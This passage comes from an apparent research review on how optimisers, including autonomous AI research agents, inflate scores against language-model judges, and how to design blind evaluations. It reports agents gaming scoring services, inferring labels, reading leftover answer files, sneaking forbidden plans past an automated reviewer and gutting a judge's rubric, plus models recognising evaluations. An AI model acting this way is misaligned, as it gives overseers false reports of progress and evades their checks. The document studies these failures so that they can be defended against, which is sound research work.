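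A judge's agreement with people or with a gold judge on ordinary outputs is a poor substitute for this kind of competence once a search begins. Agreement is a better substitute when there is no search. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) trained ranking systems on fixed sets of labels from language models, and the quality of the systems largely followed how well the labels agreed with human ones. A system that learns from fixed labels can pick up the labeller's errors, but it cannot try new outputs to find more of them. The language models that Liu and colleagues trained could try new outputs, and agreement did not predict the result.

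More search does harm within a single experiment. In Zhou's programming test, choosing the best of 16 programs instead of one at random raised the judge's excess from 20 to 59 points, but raised the share of programs that worked only from 27% to 29%. In the experiment with reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, presumably once the models had found the misleading strategy, so a shorter run would have missed it. Across experiments, though, the number of judged outputs is a bad predictor of harm, since 96 programs were enough in Gozel's experiment. Little search is needed if the generator's usual mistakes are ones the judge also makes.

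The effect of richer feedback remains mostly untested. The optimiser received no written reasons in any of the four experiments with the worst outcomes, so a bare score or verdict is enough to produce bad results. Crucible's scores rose as it gained access to more of the judge's secret information, but without a gold score for each step, nobody can tell how much of the rise was false. The re-ranked systems had the most complete feedback, the judge's exact grade for each passage, yet people still preferred their results.

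One likely reason is that those systems could only re-order existing passages and could not write text to suit the judge, as a language model in training can. An experiment could test this by giving two optimisers the same judge and feedback, letting one select from a fixed pool of passages and the other write freely, and having people score the output of both.

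## Evidence from automated researchers and production loops

AI research agents have far more freedom than the optimisers in these experiments. They can spend days reading earlier results, writing code, training models and deciding what to try next. In two studies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had teams of these agents try to raise scores on fixed evaluations. Some of the gains held on new evaluations and others disappeared, depending largely on which scores had guided the search.

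### Nine agents and unlimited scoring

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

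PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97. The run cost about $18,000.

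The agents had no direct access to the labels. They could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR. Wen and colleagues call the test data held-out but acknowledge that it was in effect a validation set, because its scores guided the search.

The agents took advantage of this by trying many random seeds, keeping the model with the best score and using it to train the next generation. They also used changes in the score to infer the labels of a few test items. The researchers had not predicted this behaviour, and when they patched the environment, the agents found other ways to exploit it. Limiting the number of submissions helped only if the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and did the same things.

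PGR is a ratio, so it magnifies small errors. If correct labels would make the student 20 points more accurate than its teacher, a false gain of 2 points adds 0.1 to the PGR. Wen and colleagues do not report how much of the 0.97 came from luck or inferred labels. But lucky seeds alone are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. With the same 20-point gap, that rise is about 15 points of accuracy, while the best of 1,000 equally good versions would gain only about 5 points by chance on a test of 1,000 items. The rest could be real improvement or a quirk of the dataset, and testing on more items from the same dataset would not distinguish them.

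Wen and colleagues also checked whether methods became more complicated as their scores rose, which could be a sign of overfitting. Later in the search, the PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed. This is only slightly reassuring, because a lucky seed can raise a method's score without making its code more complex.

### Holding back an audit

Chen and colleagues designed their evaluations to make false gains harder to achieve, with a separate role for each. Their agents trained small models to avoid one of ten failures at a time, such as deception, sycophancy or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

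| Evaluation | What the agents learned from it | How the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks | An overall score and a breakdown by benchmark | To rank the methods |
| Three tests of general capability | Pass or fail | To reject methods that did clear damage |
| One further safety benchmark | Nothing | To choose among the leading methods |
| Petri audit | Nothing | To test the chosen method |

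Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, trying to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The additional safety benchmark tested for the same failure in a different setting, but Chen and colleagues regard it as a validation set because its results were used in choosing the final method. They did not use the Petri results to select anything in these runs.

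On each safety benchmark used for ranking, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 64% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would have an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of 16%. If the score on any benchmark did not improve, the overall score was zero, so a method could not win by exploiting the quirks of one benchmark and neglecting the others.

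The agents still tried to exploit the scoring, but less successfully than in the earlier study. A monitor confirmed cheating in the records of 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others involved training data that imitated a benchmark, or a misleading description meant to get a forbidden plan past an automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. The true number may be higher, because the monitor counts only the cheating it detects.

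### Shortcuts that pass a different split

Wen and colleagues had also prepared datasets for mathematics and programming, in which a model must label a proposed solution as correct or incorrect. Each had an ordinary test split and an out-of-distribution split. For mathematics, the out-of-distribution problems came from the AIME, an American school competition, instead of the source of the training problems. For programming, they came from the same source as the training problems but were harder.

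The agents found ways to do well on both datasets without using the weak teacher or the student's own abilities. In mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. In programming, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups had more correct solutions. They also wrote and ran tests of the proposed programs, which gave them labels that the teacher was supposed to provide.

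High-scoring methods that relied on patterns in the datasets also did well on the out-of-distribution splits, probably because these splits changed the problems but not how the researchers had collected and labelled the solutions. For any given problem, correct solutions all reach the same answer, while wrong ones can reach many different answers. The most common answer therefore helps identify correct solutions to both ordinary and competition problems.

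The quirk was that the evaluation treated correct predictions as evidence of good weak-to-strong training, although an agent could make them without any such training. The labels were not at fault, since the agents' predictions were often correct. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such patterns in advance, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. After the agents found other patterns, the researchers used only the chat dataset for the main search.

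Chen and colleagues showed how narrow a gain can be when agents see scores from only one benchmark. One team of agents tried to reduce prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark that guided its search. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed −11.9% and 2.0%. The negative figure means that the trained model did worse than the untrained one on that benchmark.

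Luck is unlikely to explain much of the 70.9%. The study's benchmarks average about 200 test examples, and at that size the best of 150 equally good versions gains only 8 to 9 points by chance, as calculated earlier. Chen and colleagues chose models with much room to improve, and they retrained the winner before this comparison, which removes the luck of a particular training run. A second batch of examples from the same benchmark would therefore probably have confirmed most of the gain.

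A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, each team with scores from a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap in the HarmBench team, 24.2% in the JailbreakBench team and 79.2% in the StrongREJECT team. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks that had not guided its search, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a 0-to-1 scale. By contrast, in the main jailbreak run, where the agents had scores from both HarmBench and JailbreakBench, the leading method did beat the untrained model on StrongREJECT.

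Another way to discourage agents from gaming an evaluation is to hide about half of its metrics. In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) had AI agents turn 1,000 machine-learning papers into a collection of research tasks called Scientist World. In each task, an agent tries to improve on the paper's method, which the builder agents have reproduced. On average, a task has 16 metrics that the agent can check freely and 16 that are hidden.

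The hidden half, like the private part of a Kaggle test set, can show that a result was luck but is less likely to show that it depends on a quirk of the task, because the same builder agents prepare both halves from the same paper under the same rules. One task is to improve image classification without the usual normalisation layers, and the builders cut the dataset to 50 classes to save computing time. A method that worked only because there were so few classes would probably improve scores on both halves but fail on the full dataset.

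Lu and colleagues tested leading models on ten of these tasks. The models beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they started from that method, and in 74% when they designed one from scratch. The reported score averages the visible and hidden halves, so these percentages do not measure how often a gain on the visible half also appeared on the hidden half. An attempt that gained 60 points on the visible half and lost 20 on the hidden half would still have a positive score of 20.

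Two features of Scientist World make it harder to gain from quirks in the scoring. Its tasks are scored on measured results such as accuracy or loss instead of a judge's opinion, and its rules forbid easy gains from a larger model or more data unless the research is about those things. Lu and colleagues also had a language model rate the research quality of each attempt without seeing its score. The ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the models' scores, but some of that agreement was built in, because one of the five qualities rated was how far the attempt had moved the metric.

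### Gains that held up

The agents in Chen and colleagues' main runs had to satisfy several benchmarks at once, and their gains were much more general. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the benchmark that no agent had seen. If the methods had no real effect and each result were a coin flip, ten out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times. The researchers did not use this benchmark to pick the methods for this comparison.

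Models trained with the chosen methods also did better than the untrained models in nearly all the Petri audits, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The improvements persisted when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are good evidence that the agents had changed the models' behaviour beyond the benchmarks. They are weaker evidence of how much of each gain was real, because a method that kept only a tenth of its gain would still count as a success.

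The best method for reducing deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks that guided the search. In three-turn audits, it lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28% of the way to the best possible rating of 1. By this rough comparison, about a third of the benchmark gain carried over to the audits. The best method for prompt injection lowered the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to 1.

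Low retention on deception does not prove that most of the gain was false, because the audit is a harder test than a benchmark question. It measures the worst moment in a conversation with a determined questioner. Retention could also overstate how much of the gain was real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, and language models also graded some of the benchmarks, so the two kinds of evaluation may share quirks.

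Wen and colleagues tested whether two of their agents' ideas worked beyond the chat dataset by applying them to mathematics and programming. They could adjust the hyperparameters but not the methods. The best idea, with a PGR of 0.97 on chat, worked on both new datasets. The other worked for mathematics but failed for programming. It relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for programs.

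The agents had developed both ideas on chat data, so the ideas could not have depended on the shortcuts in the mathematics and programming datasets. The best idea's success is therefore the strongest sign that part of the 0.97 was real. The test still used the same teacher and student, and every task was a choice between two labels, so it would miss a quirk specific to those models or to two-label tasks.

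A test under production conditions was less successful. Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' leading ideas, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they failed to get a clear enough signal from the larger model, having tried only one simple method. One failed attempt with a different idea does not discredit the best one, but it shows that a high PGR on small models does not guarantee a useful gain on a large one.

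Lu and colleagues also found some transfer to new tasks. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to propose research ideas, first on examples from earlier attempts and then on the measured results of 1,500 ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model from OpenAI, carried out its proposals for ten papers not used in training. On a scale where 0 matches the paper's own method, the median score rose from 41 before training to 84 after the first stage and 106 after the second. New papers are a better test than the hidden half of a familiar task, but the same automated process built all the tasks, so the small model could have learned what scores well on tasks of that kind.

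### The winner and the median method

A method at the top of a leaderboard may not be better than one in the middle. Chen and colleagues checked this for two failures. They ranked every method that passed the capability tests and improved all the benchmarks, then ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods from different parts of the ranking. Lower ratings indicate safer behaviour.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
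|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. On prompt injection, the median method gained 6.2 points and the winner gained 6.6. On deception, the winner did no better than the median method, with a margin of error from about 1.1 points worse to 0.6 points better. The lowest-ranked deception method improved on every benchmark that guided the search, but it left the model worse than no training did.

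Chen and colleagues offer three possible readings. The benchmarks may have a ceiling, above which higher scores no longer correspond to anything the audit measures. The models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could reach, since they were small and each method had only about 30 minutes of training. Or the returns may be log-linear, meaning the audit rating improves by the same amount each time the benchmark score grows by a given factor. Such returns look flat near the top of an ordinary scale.

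The ceiling is the most worrying of these explanations, because it would mean that the agents' gains later in the search came from luck and quirks. The deception results fit it somewhat better than the prompt-injection results do, because the winner did no better on deception even though a rating of 5.4 left plenty of room for improvement. The prompt-injection rating of 2.5 left little. This is only weak evidence, since there were just four methods for each of the two failures.

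Another experiment shows that methods with similar benchmark scores can have very different audit results. Chen and colleagues repeated two searches, but allowed the agents to train only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. For sycophancy, the new winner beat the original on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the new winner matched the original on the benchmarks and was far safer in the audit. These were single searches, so the novelty requirement may not have caused either difference.

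### What the agents gave up for the score

An optimiser can also raise a score by sacrificing something the score does not measure. The three capability tests in the main runs were meant to prevent this, but they could detect only large losses. With 200 to 300 questions each, a method failed only if its result dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points.

On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the reported methods scored lower than the untrained model for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass, but ten drops out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, as are the ten improvements out of ten on the unseen safety benchmark. The agents had therefore made the models safer but somewhat less useful, and the loss went undetected because the pass-or-fail rule had wide margins.

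An even simpler way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests. In their single-benchmark jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for the accepted methods. Choosing by benchmark score alone would have selected a model that refuses nearly everything.

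In some further runs, Petri itself supplied the score. Twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety measures at once, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter one. The researchers expected excessive refusals and again set a limit on them. Of the 73 submissions they rejected for the smaller model, 69 broke this limit. The best rejected submission scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one.

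Both winners were barely within the refusal limit. The rule rejected a submission only if the whole margin of error for its refusal rating lay above the untrained model's range, and in each run the lower end of the winner's margin was almost exactly at the top of that range. Searching for the highest score among acceptable submissions tends to select one near the limit. It also favours submissions whose refusals happened to measure low, so when an optimiser is tested against a threshold repeatedly, luck can affect which submissions pass, just as it can affect their scores.

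Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% of the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. In this experiment, Petri audits guided the search, and both percentages come from the same kind of audit. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the audits in the main runs.

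### Prompt loops in production

Wahi's field report describes loops that, over several months, improved prompts for real work, mostly contract review. The ten test sets were small, with 9 to 100 cases each. On one set of 47 contracts, the system reached a pass rate of 100%. When Wahi repeated the test in a clean run, without tools or leftover files, it passed 32 cases (68.1%). On six of the sets, the reported pass rate was 100% in every first run but ranged from 35.3% to 88.9% in clean runs.

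The missing 32 points came from the agents finding the expected answers in files from earlier evaluations, not from luck or the judge's preferences. A second split would have given the same false result if its answers had been in the same place. The cheating was discovered because the system passed a faulty case that required it to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, an answer that no honest reading of the contract could produce.

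Another incident in the report was clearly caused by a scoring quirk. The loop was rewriting the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program silently recorded a 3 for everything. The constant 3 had a lower average error against the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had (0.92, down from 0.96), so the loop accepted the empty rubric. A second split would probably have confirmed this improvement, because a constant 3 would be just as close to the average rating there.

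Faulty labels can also cause a loop to remove good behaviour. In one set of contracts, a data-processing error had marked some violations as acceptable. The system correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, but the judge counted this as a mistake. To correct this supposed mistake, the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which made the system worse at its job.

Wahi also tried to repair the code judge by rewriting its rubric, but four rounds of changes did not raise its agreement with the reference ratings above the initial 46.3%. The next change left the rubric alone and required the judge to give its reasons before its rating. Agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. With 54 code directories, that is five more matches than in the previous round and three more than at the start, so the improvement is less certain than the percentages make it seem.

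One gain in the report appeared to hold. On the largest set, an optimised prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers gains this similar unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out gain was two cases, and results usually vary by one case between runs, which would have changed the gain to about 16 or 5 points. The same kind of judge also scored both groups, so the result provides little evidence about whether the gain depends on the judge's quirks.

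In about 50 rounds, automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed a review by a language model but then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The proposing model could also optimise against the reviewer, because the reviewer gave reasons for each rejection and allowed up to three revisions. Wahi points out that a change accepted on the last attempt may be better, or may only be better suited to this reviewer.

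All the loops used a single family of models on private systems, so nobody else can rerun them. Wahi recorded the failures while trying to improve the systems, not by looking for failures systematically, so their number is weak evidence of how common such failures are. In a later paper, Wahi treats the cases as evidence that exploitation and loss of ability occur, but not as a controlled measurement of how quality changes during a search.

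## What makes an evaluation blind

The summarisation team's candidate for a blind metric is a reader test, in which people answer factual questions about each article from its summary alone. The test can show how much of the 1.4-point gain is real only if it meets several conditions, each of which prevents a different kind of error.

### Nothing flows back

During the search, nobody may act on a result from the reader test. The most obvious way to break this rule is to give the program reader scores after every round, because it will then fit its prompts to the readers, just as it fitted them to the judge.

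Selection is easier to overlook. If the team takes the five best prompts from the search and uses the reader test to choose among them, the winner's reader score again includes some luck. With five equally good prompts and independent errors, the highest score is on average 1.2 standard errors too high. The team may still choose this way, as Chen and colleagues did with their additional safety benchmark, but the team then needs another evaluation to measure the winner.

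Deciding when to stop has the same effect. Suppose the team runs the reader test every 20 rounds and keeps the prompt from the round where readers did best. The team has then chosen the highest of ten measurements, which adds about 1.5 standard errors under the same assumptions, even though the program never received a reader score.

Even a brief look at the results can influence the search, as the team leader's Friday readings of the second split did. The simplest safeguard is to run the reader test after the search has finished. If readers are available only earlier, someone outside the team can hold the results until the search ends.

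### The same property in a different form

The reader test must measure the same property as the judge. If the judge scored accuracy but the reader test measured how much people enjoyed the summaries, a prompt that made the summaries more accurate might score no better on the test, and the team would dismiss a real gain.

Chen and colleagues set two criteria for the benchmark they hid from their agents. It had to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks that guided the search, because the same failure can have different causes. For example, training that stops a model from lying under pressure may not stop it from lying when its instructions tell it to. The hidden benchmark also had to come from a different distribution, so that a method could not succeed by fitting the material in the scored benchmarks.

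These criteria conflict. A test that differs more from the scored set exposes more false gains, but a low score on it may only mean that a real gain does not generalise to that test.

The study used three kinds of difference:

- A *scenario split* keeps the benchmark and changes the situations. For power seeking, the hidden test used games that the scored set had left out.
- A *domain split* uses another dataset. For hallucination, the hidden test asked whether summaries were consistent with their sources.
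- A *format split* changes the form of the task. For prompt injection, the hidden test had the model act as an agent with tools.

Of the ten hidden benchmarks, two changed only the scenario, six changed the domain, and two changed both domain and format.

Neither criterion concerns the scorer, so a hidden benchmark could satisfy both and still reward phrases that the judge scores highly, if a similar language model graded it with a similar rubric. The table ranks six evaluations roughly by how many kinds of error they can reveal. It assumes that no results have been used to develop the system and that the scorer stays the same, except where noted.

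| Evaluation | Item luck | Shortcuts tied to one source or subject | Tricks that suit one format | The judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second split | Yes | No | No | No |
| New scorer, same outputs | No | No | Sometimes | Yes, where its own errors differ |
| Scenario split | Yes | Some | No | No |
| Domain split | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Few |
| Format split | Yes | Some | Yes | Those that depend on the format |
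| Human assessment of new outputs from ordinary use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most, except those that people share |

A team can combine several of these changes. If the reader test uses new articles, it changes the items, the format and the scorer, so it could reveal all four kinds of error.

Human assessment meets the condition in the table's last row only when people check the property itself. People asked for a quick overall rating may reward a confident tone, much as a language model does. Wahi advises researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures, because expert reviews and separately written tests are also imperfect.

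### Judges that err together

A team might try to get independent scoring by replacing its judge with a panel. If the members made their mistakes independently, a majority would rarely be wrong. In practice they often make the same mistakes, and a standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this costs. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

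effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, the formula gives at most 2.6 independent judges, however large the panel.

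The formula describes the precision of an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often a majority vote is right. Kohli measured that directly. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings.

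More accurate judges can be even less independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a set of answer pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found stronger correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models from Google (0.40), so using judges from several companies may achieve little.

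A more independent panel is not always more accurate. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

A different type of judge can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of automated scorer, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Its data cannot separate the possible causes, which include shared training, unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human raters.

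Shared errors matter more when an optimiser is involved. A panel can outvote one member's error but not an error that most members share, and the optimiser keeps whatever the panel accepts. These correlations were also measured on ordinary outputs. In Zhou's self-play experiment, training against a unanimous panel increased the share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. When a panel of judges is meant to check an optimised system, some of those examples should come from that system, because it may have learned to produce outputs that fool several judges. Whoever checks the examples must withhold the results from the optimiser.

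### Fixed in advance, locked away and able to fail

The team should write down the reader test before the search begins, including the questions, the number of readers and the rule for discarding careless answers. Otherwise it can choose whichever version of the test makes the new prompt look best, even unintentionally. For example, someone who has noticed that the winning summaries are full of figures may write questions about figures.

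Chen and colleagues applied a similar rule to their agents' accounts of their own work. Each agent described its method and the reasons for it before training, and the system stored that description permanently, so the agent could not invent a better rationale after seeing the result.

Access rights have to keep the test data from the agents, because telling them not to look is not enough. The agents in Wahi's contract reviews found expected answers in files left over from earlier evaluations. Chen and colleagues stored the hidden data under a separate user account, where only the evaluator could read it. The agents' programs ran under another account, which let them submit a model and collect summary scores but not open the test data.

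A metric also needs to be able to show that a system has done badly. Before the search, the team can plant faults in some summaries, such as a missing "not" or a wrong casualty figure, and have readers score them. If the readers' scores do not fall, the test would miss the same faults in the winning prompt's summaries. Gozel checked hidden tests this way, using deliberately broken programs.

For each candidate benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were right and that bad responses showed the intended failure rather than a misunderstanding of the task. They also required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a model near the top has little room to improve and one near zero may be unable to do the task.

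The number of items limits how small a change a metric can detect. Chen and colleagues required at least 25 gradable samples, which would give a score near 50% a margin of error of about 20 points. At the study's average of about 200 examples, the margin is 7 points, so a smaller loss of quality could easily go unnoticed.

### Tests that look like tests

A model can defeat a metric that its developers kept secret if it recognises that it is being tested. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the term *regime leakage* for cues that distinguish evaluation from ordinary use, such as a prompt's structure, its formatting and the tools available. The paper cites an experiment in which language models could tell evaluation from deployment at rates well above chance, even after the experimenters removed explicit markers.

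A search can favour such behaviour without anyone intending it. If every scored item looks like a test, a version that behaves well only in tests gets the same score as one that behaves well everywhere, so the search may keep either. If the blind metric also looks like a test, it will confirm the gain in both cases. Santos-Grueiro argues that more tests do not solve this problem, because tests that are recognisable as tests only add evidence about behaviour under testing.

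Santos-Grueiro tried to remove the cue by training models so that a simple probe could no longer read it from their internal activations. The models had been deliberately given faults, such as writing insecure code in response to a trigger. The training reduced the faults without a measurable loss of usefulness. But in some cases the fault disappeared while the probe could still read the cue, and in others the fault returned as the training pressure increased. The probe is a kind of judge that the training optimises against. When it no longer detects the cue, the model may have lost the information or may still represent it in a form the probe cannot read.

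When Petri audits guided the search, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of evaluation. That rule does not reduce any awareness the model already had. Drawing test items from real use should help more, since it removes differences between tests and real use rather than trying to make the model ignore them.

### Promises, unknown answers and hidden results

Some organisers rely on competitors to keep a test blind. In *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, Küpers (2026) plans 600 English items with translations into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two written forms of a language spoken in Namibia and Angola. Of these, 180 form a "blind" set that determines the headline score. Küpers intends to publish these 180 items with their reference translations, and people who submit systems promise not to look at them during development.

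This arrangement is cheap, and anyone can rerun the scoring. It should also discourage honest teams from adjusting their prompts to the headline items. But nobody can check whether a team has kept the promise, and Küpers expects web crawlers to collect the translations eventually. A developer could then train on them without knowing it.

The 180 items share their translators and automatic scoring with the other 420, so they are a second split even if everyone keeps the promise. A planned round of human ratings on 50 items would add a different scorer. About 30% of the items paraphrase questions that users sent to a WhatsApp assistant, which may also make them look less like a test.

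The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) depends far less on competitors' honesty. Every two years since 1994, it has tested methods that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Laboratories tell the organisers which structures they expect to determine soon, and teams submit predictions before the experimental results become public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the results. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, the assessors do not know who made which prediction.

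In 2026, the Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs CASP, scheduled modelling to end on 31 August. In its guidelines, PDBj, the Japanese branch of the protein databank, asked laboratories for the experimental data by 1 September. If a laboratory had not yet finished its work, competitors could not look up the answer or train on it.

Some answers do exist during the contest. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* describes CASP's structures as "known but unpublished". The guidelines therefore forbid laboratories to release their data in papers, databases or conference talks until modelling is over. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* reports that in the seventh round the organisers usually gave human teams three weeks and automated servers 48 hours, so that fewer targets would be lost to early release of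 experimental information. CASP therefore also requires some trust, mainly in the people who supply the answers.

CASP also compares predictions with experimental measurements, which are much harder to game than a language model scoring with a rubric. But teams see the results of each round and can adapt to the assessors' measures before the next, even though each round uses new proteins.

Blind analysis in physics hides the result from people who already hold the data. In one common method, a computer adds a secret constant to the quantity the physicists are measuring. They see only the shifted value while they decide which data to discard and how to correct for faults. Once they have settled on an analysis, they remove the constant. Otherwise, they might keep looking for faults while the value disagreed with their expectations and stop when it agreed.

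The summarisation team could do something similar by labelling the old and new prompts A and B at random, then deciding which readers' answers to discard before anyone learned which prompt was which. This would keep the analysts' hopes from influencing the measurement. A team could also use CASP's method of withholding the correct answers from competitors.

### When a blind result blocks a release

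Suppose the reader test finds no gain, and the team decides not to release the new prompt. If the team then resumes the search, the test result has influenced the search. But if the result could never stop a release, there would be little reason to run the test.

The 2025 LessWrong post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that rejecting a system that fails a misalignment detector is much safer than training it to pass. In its example, a developer has many ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. The detector passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change is enough to make a misaligned system pass.

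If the developer adds a penalty for failing the detector to the training objective, a misaligned system will probably learn to pass without becoming aligned, so the chance of alignment stays near 10%. If the developer instead trains without the detector, discards every system that fails and tries another idea at random, 9% of all attempts are aligned and pass, and 9% are misaligned and pass. A system that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned. It takes five or six attempts on average to get a system that passes.

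The post acknowledges that real developers use earlier validation scores to decide what to try next, rather than choosing ideas at random. This makes overfitting possible again, although according to the post it is far less of a problem in practice. The post also notes that when few ideas work, a system that passes a weak detector is still unlikely to be aligned. If 1% of ideas work and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

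One commenter objected that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that each failure should therefore lower confidence in the remaining ideas. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. A system that passes on the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% if the pass comes after one failure, and to about 1% after two. A reported pass is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed before it.

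The reply also disputes that keeping the detector out of training is always better. The odds that a passing system is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of aligned systems divided by that of misaligned ones. Training on the detector lowers this ratio but may raise the initial odds. If it raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60% and made the detector useless, a passing system would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from rejection. A developer who can afford only one or two training runs may also be unable to discard a system that fails.

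According to both posts, training on a detector tends to make it a worse measure. They differ mainly on whether a developer should sometimes accept that loss to get a better system. The numbers are invented, so they do not show which policy would work better for a real detector. They do support keeping at least one measure out of training, because without one the developer could not tell whether the training had helped.

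Telling the team only whether a release passed or failed reveals little about particular items, as the bound on released bits shows, but repeated attempts are still risky. If each bad version has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent bad versions will pass. The team should limit the number of attempts in advance and report how many it used. If it needs to study the failures in detail, it can move the reader test into the scored set and prepare a new blind metric for the next release.

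### Budgets, retirement and cost

Repeated use therefore gradually turns a blind metric into an ordinary validation set. A team can slow this with a use budget, which limits how often anyone may consult the metric and how much each consultation reveals. The statistical bounds can help the team set a budget that limits lucky gains, but not one that limits gains from exploiting the metric's quirks. For example, a single report that readers overlook errors in long summaries could teach the team how to exploit the test.

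A metric needs replacing once someone involved in the search has seen its items or its detailed results, or once its answers may have entered training data. It also stops being useful when nearly every system does well on it. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the 2024 contest had no missed target folds among single protein domains, so that part of the problem is nearly solved. For 2026, the organisers replaced single proteins with the interfaces of protein complexes in the category where methods estimate the accuracy of other teams' predictions.

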